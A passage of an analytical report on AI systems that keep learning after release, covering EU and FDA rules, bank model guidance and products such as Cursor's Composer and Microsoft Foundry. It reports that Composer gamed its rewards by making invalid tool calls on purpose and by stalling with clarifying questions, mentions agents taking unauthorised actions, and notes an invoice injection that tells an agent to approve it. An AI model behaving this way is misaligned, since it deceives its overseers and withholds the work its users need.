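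A dishonest employee is a harder problem. A clerk working with a fraudster could approve every false invoice and otherwise behave perfectly, much like a gaslight troll with a good record. The firm would have to check her approvals against something she doesn't control, such as delivery records or the supplier's own accounts. The agent also reads text from outside the firm. A supplier could add an instruction to an invoice for the agent to approve it, and keeping the weights fixed wouldn't prevent this. Such an instruction is closer to "repeat after me" than anything a clerk is likely to do.

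## How the law treats AI systems that change after deployment

The oven maker can decide how far to trust its clerks' corrections, because hardly any law governs how an invoice agent learns. A company that sells software for diagnosing lung disease or ranking job applicants has less freedom. American and European law lets these products keep learning after release, but mostly in ways the company has described and assessed beforehand. Other changes can require a new assessment.

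### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The EU's AI Act covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (European Commission, *Article 3*), so it regulates learning systems without banning them. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight.

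Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that this exception covers systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

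Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month on employers' decisions. If the first assessment covered monthly retraining and limited how much accuracy could change, the company can release each new version within those limits without another assessment. Adding a feature that judges personality from video would probably require a new one. Providers of hiring tools do the assessment themselves, so the exemption saves them work, but they wouldn't have had to wait for official approval anyway.

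It is unclear how much learning the exemption allows. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to define the planned changes. If regulators accepted a plan that said only that the model would improve with use, almost any change would be exempt, but little learning would qualify if they required the plan to list every new behaviour.

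Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, the ranking program receives performance data only on people employers hire, and employers mostly hire people it ranked highly. If it slightly underrates older applicants, few of them will be hired, so it will get little evidence of its error. The wording does not limit the duty to systems whose weights change, so a frozen model that kept notes on successful applicants might be covered too.

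A July 2026 amendment, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No one will have to rely on the exemption for at least a year.

### When a customer's training creates a new provider

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a customer who fine-tunes one of these models could become a provider, but only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Freshfields explains that if the customer can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the limit is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk (the most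 capable ones) and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others.

An ordinary firm will never come close to the limit. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the limit for Llama 3 70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, is about 5 trillion. If the oven maker trained once on each week's 600,000 tokens of invoices, it would reach the limit in about 160,000 years. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that even a customer who exceeded the limit would have duties only for the modification.

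The original developer has no such limit. Orrick reports that everything the developer does to a model after the main training run, before or after release, counts as part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A shared model that learned while in use would therefore legally remain the same model, however much it changed. But developers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the lifecycle, which would be harder if the model kept changing.

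The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it wouldn't stop a developer from keeping a learning model in the laboratory and selling tested snapshots of it.

### From locked algorithms to change plans

American regulators of medical devices have more experience with this problem. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguished "locked" algorithms, which only the manufacturer can modify and whose every change it has to check, from "adaptive" ones, which learn from new data as people use them (Zagoudis, 2019). The FDA's procedures suited locked algorithms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a significant change generally requires a new submission.

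In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress wrote it into law. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without seeking authorisation again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts set out in a December 2024 version.

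The first part describes each planned change. In the 2024 version, the FDA recommended including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing will address the risks. A plan for a tool that reads lung scans could cover retraining on more scans of the same kind or accepting scans from another make of scanner, but it couldn't change the tool's intended use.

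The 2024 text explicitly included devices that software updates automatically, also called "continuous learning". Manufacturers have to state whether updates will be automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every copy will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately. The FDA said it would consider automatic updates, though they add complexity, and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries on them. So in principle, a device could keep learning while in use, and each hospital's copy could learn separately.

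Every update still has to follow the protocol. FDA officials stressed in a webinar on the policy, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. But a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling a device that is legally "adulterated and misbranded", which the FDA can seize. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

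### Few plans, and the cost of testing each update

Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. The researchers who counted them thought the process was accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, and suspected some unidentified barrier. But some manufacturers may not want to change their devices often.

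No authorised device is publicly known to keep learning from use without a person approving the updates. This is hard to verify because the public documents for 17% of the plans don't report a modification protocol.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers of Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, retrained the locked device under its authorised plan and tested it on patients who weren't in the training data. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). The developers also had to confirm that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients before they released it as the new shared model.

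Testing can make separate learners impractical in medicine. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases and its manufacturer has to show, at the usual standard of statistical confidence, that it detects more than 85%. To have an 80% chance of succeeding, the manufacturer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 282$$

patients with the disease. A manufacturer can find them across many hospitals. One hospital that sees 20 such patients a year would need 14 years to test its own version, and it couldn't use those patients for training. Local learning would be much easier to validate for a common condition.

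Frequent updates also raise the chance that a weak version passes by luck. At the same standard, a version that detects exactly 85% of cases has a 2.5% chance of passing. If every version were that weak and the manufacturer tested each on new patients, the chance that at least one of *n* passed would be 1 − 0.975<sup>*n*</sup>. Over a year, that is about 10% for four updates and more than 99.9% for daily ones. A stricter test would lower this chance but require more patients for every update.

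### Medical devices built on language models

The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI medical devices in June 2026, apparently none of them generative. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. By then the FDA had published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking how it should regulate such devices. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. It accepted comments until 19 October.

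In the paper, the FDA asked whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This question could matter a great deal for live learning. Manufacturers might have to repeat benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of a device's work, and watch for declining performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is sceptical because, in her experience, the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make this trade. She also notes that the quality rules require checks after a design change, but a generative system may change continuously, with no distinct event to trigger them.

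These questions would also apply to a frozen model. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA's paper includes changes to prompts and retrieval among the ways a device can evolve. If a diagnostic agent's notes on past cases altered its diagnoses, the manufacturer might have to control those notes much as it would control new weights. It would also have to notice when its supplier updates the underlying model.

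When each copy of a model learns separately, it can be unclear who made the device. The FDA Group (2026), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that Mosaic Clinical Technologies has petitioned the FDA about models that read both images and text. The company asks whether a model sold for later fine-tuning on one hospital's data is itself a device that needs clearance, and whether it is a finished product or a component. The FDA's answer could affect whether the vendor or the hospital has to validate each adapted version.

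### Models in banks

American banks have followed guidance on checking their models since 2011. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that someone with enough expertise and independence challenge a model, and that banks generally validate the model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank sets limits or monitors the model more closely. How often the bank revalidates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

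The guidance would allow a bank to use a credit-risk model that recalibrated itself every night, although the bank would have to work out how to validate a model that changed so often. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used the invoice agent to pay its suppliers would therefore have to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information on such systems, so the exclusion may be temporary.

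### Britain, China and American states

Britain has no general AI statute like the EU's. In 2023, its medicines regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change plans. Under these principles, a manufacturer should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and largely exempt firms that use the technology only internally. Under technical requirements published in 2024, providers are to repeat their own safety assessment after important updates. That suits a model released in versions, but a provider whose model changed every hour would have to decide which changes were important enough to require a new assessment.

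California leaves a similar decision to developers. Its frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial. If a model learned live, its developer would have to decide when thousands of small updates added up to a new version. Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024 and later postponed, followed Europe in exempting learned changes that had been determined in advance.

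### The four outcomes in a clinic and an accounts department

For the invoice agent and a tool that diagnoses lung disease, these rules would work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Invoice agent | Diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with memory | No approval needed | The weights need no new review, but notes that affect diagnoses may |
| Separate learners | No approval needed; the firm's training is far below the EU's one-third limit | A plan can allow each hospital's copy to adapt, if there are enough patients to test it |
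| Shared model with checked updates | No approval needed, but privacy law limits what the developer can learn from | The best fit for existing plans, as with Fibresolve |
| Shared model that learns live | The same privacy limits; the developer may also have to keep assessing systemic risk | Possible in principle within an authorised plan; no known example |

For the diagnostic tool, the law can be read as accommodating continuous learning or as favoring periodic updates, and the evidence so far fits the second reading better. The law doesn't require frozen models, since Congress and the EU both wrote provisions for products that change after release, and the FDA's guidance names continuous learning. But the manufacturer has to specify what may change and show that the device remains safe, which is much easier for a quarterly update than for a model that learns from every patient. A manufacturer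 could automate the tests and run them before each small update, but the more carefully it did this, the more the process would resemble releasing checked versions.

Privacy law is the main legal obstacle to shared learning in the accounts department. Invoices contain the names, addresses and bank details of sole traders, which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart. A developer needs a lawful basis for training on this data, and people can sometimes demand that the developer erase it, which is difficult once a shared model has been trained on it. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. They also apply to notes and adapters, which are easier to delete.

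Most office work is like the invoice agent's in this respect. Drafting contracts, answering customers' questions, writing software and booking travel aren't high-risk under the AI Act merely because an AI does them. Even in health care, Congress has excluded hospitals' administrative software from the FDA's authority, so a hospital wouldn't need the FDA's permission to let an agent learn how to pay suppliers. If AI models in offices stay frozen, it will mostly be because sellers and customers prefer them that way.

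A firm can still move into a stricter category without changing its software much. The oven maker might record how often each clerk's corrections are right, so that the agent can give more weight to corrections from reliable clerks. If the company then used the agent to evaluate the clerks' performance, the system could fall into the AI Act's high-risk category, which includes AI intended for monitoring and evaluating workers.

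## What companies have shipped and what the market has rewarded

Most office software is unregulated, so its sales are a fair test of the argument that competition will favour AI that learns on the job. By December 2026 customers could buy several products that improve with use, most of which store what they learn as text. The best-documented exception is Cursor, a code editor whose maker retrains its models several times a day on how programmers respond to them.

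### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor's Composer is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains it. Each round takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and Cursor adjusts all the model's weights to increase them. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has got significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

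Cursor moves quickly because this kind of training works best on data from the model being trained. Older data makes the training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds of training produced them. But they were measured while people did their own work, which is true of few of the experiments on learning agents.

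Tab, an older Cursor model, predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

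The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Most of the improvement came from interrupting programmers less. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

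Composer is a shared model whose weights don't change during a session, and Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. Tab is closer to live learning, because a round of updates takes only 1.5 to 2 hours and Jackson and colleagues mention no test before each release. A bad suggestion from Tab distracts a programmer only for a moment, so Cursor can take more risk with it than a bank could with an agent that makes payments.

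Neither model learns a job in the way Patel means. If a programmer corrects Composer, her correction becomes a tiny part of the data for an update that everyone receives, and the model is unlikely to retain her preference the next day. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring Composer closer to a set of models that each learn separately.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

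Composer also found ways to earn better rewards without doing better work. Cursor used to discard any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting the failures.

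Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing. The rate of edits would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. An invoice agent that lost reward only for wrong bookings could likewise learn to pass every difficult invoice to a clerk.

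Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the feedback comes from real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer who needed an edit will complain. The argument is a good one when faults in the work show quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but the oven maker took three months to discover that it had paid freight twice.

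### What Microsoft Foundry changes, and who approves it

Microsoft sells a slower kind of improvement through Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes the version announced in November. A team defines what a good answer looks like, finds a recurring failure in the records of its agent's work, tests a possible fix, and compares the result with the agent currently in use. If the team releases the new agent, it becomes the baseline for the next round.

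Most of this loop does not change the weights. According to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026), the optimizer can rewrite an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, or choose a different model. For agents that run a customer's own code, it can also rewrite skills, which are reusable written procedures. To change the weights, customers use a separate service, Programmed Training, in which they write the training procedure and Microsoft supplies the hardware. Both were still in preview in November.

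Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026) recommends starting with text and calls learning with frozen weights "cheap, fast, and often enough on its own". In its example, a customer support agent's score rose from 0.60 to 0.92 with better instructions, skills and tools. The agent had started with almost no instructions, so any careful developer would have achieved part of that gain by hand. Victor Dibia, a Microsoft researcher, gives most teams the same advice in *Agents That Improve Over Time* and adds that evaluation costs more than optimisation.

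People can intervene at several points. In the scheduled version that Microsoft (2026) describes, people first review the labels on a sample of the agent's past work. The optimizer then searches for a better configuration, and the customer's release software sends the best candidate to an engineer for review. The candidate must then pass tests on cases the optimizer hasn't used. Brady says the optimizer never changes a working agent automatically.

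Tests can do harm before the approval step. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) warns that the evaluation runs the agent's real tools, so a trial version of the invoice agent could pay a supplier. The oven maker would have to give the trial version a test copy of the accounts system. Microsoft also warns that if there are too few recorded failures, the optimizer may test a fix on the same conversations it used to design the fix. Success then wouldn't show that the fix works on new invoices.

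Other companies leave more to the software. *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a product that keeps adjusting agents after customers start using them. The customer sets goals, such as accuracy, cost and following business rules. When an agent fails, Autoloop rewrites the part of its blueprint responsible, scoring each proposed change against all the goals. The blueprint is a program made of business rules and instructions, so the customer can read what has changed.

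"Continuous" can also describe ordinary releases. Microsoft uses the term "continuous fine-tuning" for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with more than 20 million users. But it trained the latest model for suggesting code on over 400,000 samples from public code and on artificial examples. With this model, users kept over 30% more of the suggested code, although Microsoft had changed the surrounding software at the same time.

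### Assistants that remember and models that don't learn

No leading general model is publicly known to learn live from its users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrasted Tab with most other providers' models, which came out as named releases every few months. Companies still sell the leading models this way. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to replace an earlier version, at a 20% lower price. Outsiders can't rule out small unannounced updates, since some models have no date in their names.

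Customers seem to care about unannounced changes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic changed course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5. The downgrading was unrelated to learning, but a model that changed every hour would leave customers even less sure what they were buying.

The main assistants offer memory instead. Claude and ChatGPT can both greet a returning user with knowledge of her projects, because they keep text about her while the weights remain the same for everyone. These products differ more in how they check a change than in whether they can make one:

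| Product | What changes | Check before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude memory | Text about the user | No routine review; the user can correct it later |
| Foundry's optimizer | Instructions, skills, tool descriptions or choice of model | Automatic tests and a developer's approval |
| Kore.ai's Autoloop | The agent's blueprint | Automatic scoring against the customer's goals |
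| Foundry's Programmed Training | The customer's weights | The customer decides what to release |
| Cursor's Composer | Shared weights | Automatic tests |

Personal memory gets the least checking of these, probably because a bad memory affects one person, who can delete it. Shao and colleagues' experiments suggest that memory needs more checking in agents that can issue refunds or write code.

### What buyers have paid for

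Frozen models have sold extremely well. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, when everything the company sold ran on fixed weights. This is strong evidence that buyers will accept a model that can't learn, but weaker evidence that they prefer one, because nobody has offered them a leading model that learns a job by updating its weights. Investors may also expect Anthropic to develop such a model, since Amodei has said the company is working on it.

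Cursor's revenue is weak evidence that the market rewards learning. The newsletter *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (2026) reports that Cursor's sales had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by February 2026. But Composer 1.5 came out that same month, so the gains from retraining it can explain little of that revenue. Cursor also lets its customers use Claude and GPT models.

The later Composer 2.5 competes largely on price. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it cost $0.44 per task on one set of coding tests, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model, and attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. The product is successful, but no published figures show how much of its sales come from retraining on live use rather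 than from a cheap base model and a popular editor.

Investors are also funding companies devoted to continual learning, such as Engram, which raised $98 million. This shows that some well-informed people expect demand for such learning. Customers' spending would be better evidence, but these companies are too young to have much revenue.

Microsoft is betting that customers will want to rent models but own the records, tests and skills that make up their learning. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) argues that every organisation has access to the same leading models, so a firm's advantage comes from its own data, expertise and feedback. Microsoft hosts more than 11,000 models, and its routing software chooses among 44 of them, so it profits if customers treat models as interchangeable. It also profits if customers keep their records, tests and skills in Foundry.

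### The cost of changing models

Models are less interchangeable than that pitch suggests. In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took over a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless.

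The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55% of these respondents. The other 45% said they either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to one model and then find that another "just maybe acts differently".

So customers can be locked in to a vendor even if its model doesn't learn. Prompts, tools and tests already make an application hard to move to another model, even if the firm holds all of them as text. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, one model's notes helped another, but a firm that can move its notes may still have weeks of other work to do. The survey had no question about which parts of the applications people had to change, so we can't tell from it how much of the work came from notes.

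For a small firm, this cost can outweigh any saving. At the earlier assumptions of 25,000 tokens an invoice and £2 per million tokens, the oven maker spends about £780 a year on its model, so a rival that was 20% cheaper would save it £156. If changing models took an engineer three weeks at £1,500 a week, the firm would need nearly 29 years to recover the £4,500. A better model that saved a clerk five minutes on one invoice in 20 would save £1,300 a year, and the firm would recover the cost in about three and a half years. With the better model, a company with a hundred times as many invoices could recover it in about two weeks.

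The survey asked about changing models, though, not vendors. When a vendor retires a model, moving to that vendor's next one may also require new prompts and tests. Customers who have to redo this work anyway can consider other vendors too. Regular retirements therefore make it easier for customers to leave a vendor, as long as the old model hasn't learned anything they would lose by switching.

Models that learn by updating their weights could change this. If a vendor kept a customer's corrections and used them to train each new model in advance, staying would be much easier than leaving. Patel's prediction of captive customers depends on vendors doing this well and on customers not keeping their own copies of the corrections.

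Having to repeat the work for each new model has discouraged at least one large company from fine-tuning. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for its shopping agent during internal testing, which improved accuracy but not enough. It later decided to fine-tune less. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, said that fine-tuning takes a specialist team, which has to start again with each new model. If better models keep arriving every few months, many firms may decide that notes are good enough, even if an adapter would do slightly better for a while.

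### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies also act on concerns other than competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay.

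Earlier restraint followed specific problems. Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The November decision is a better counterexample to the idea that competition alone drives these companies, because Anthropic gave up time when no incident had forced it to.

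Competition still limits how much a company will give up. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had earlier dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready, because its rivals were pressing ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the group, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). But he argued that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably international agreement.

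Anthropic delayed a more capable model, not one that learns on the job, so the delay is only indirect evidence about whether a company would hold back continual learning. It does show that a leading company will sometimes put testing and security ahead of speed. Pausing live learning would be harder on customers, because they would lose improvements they had come to expect every day, whereas Anthropic's customers can keep using its current models while they wait for the next one.
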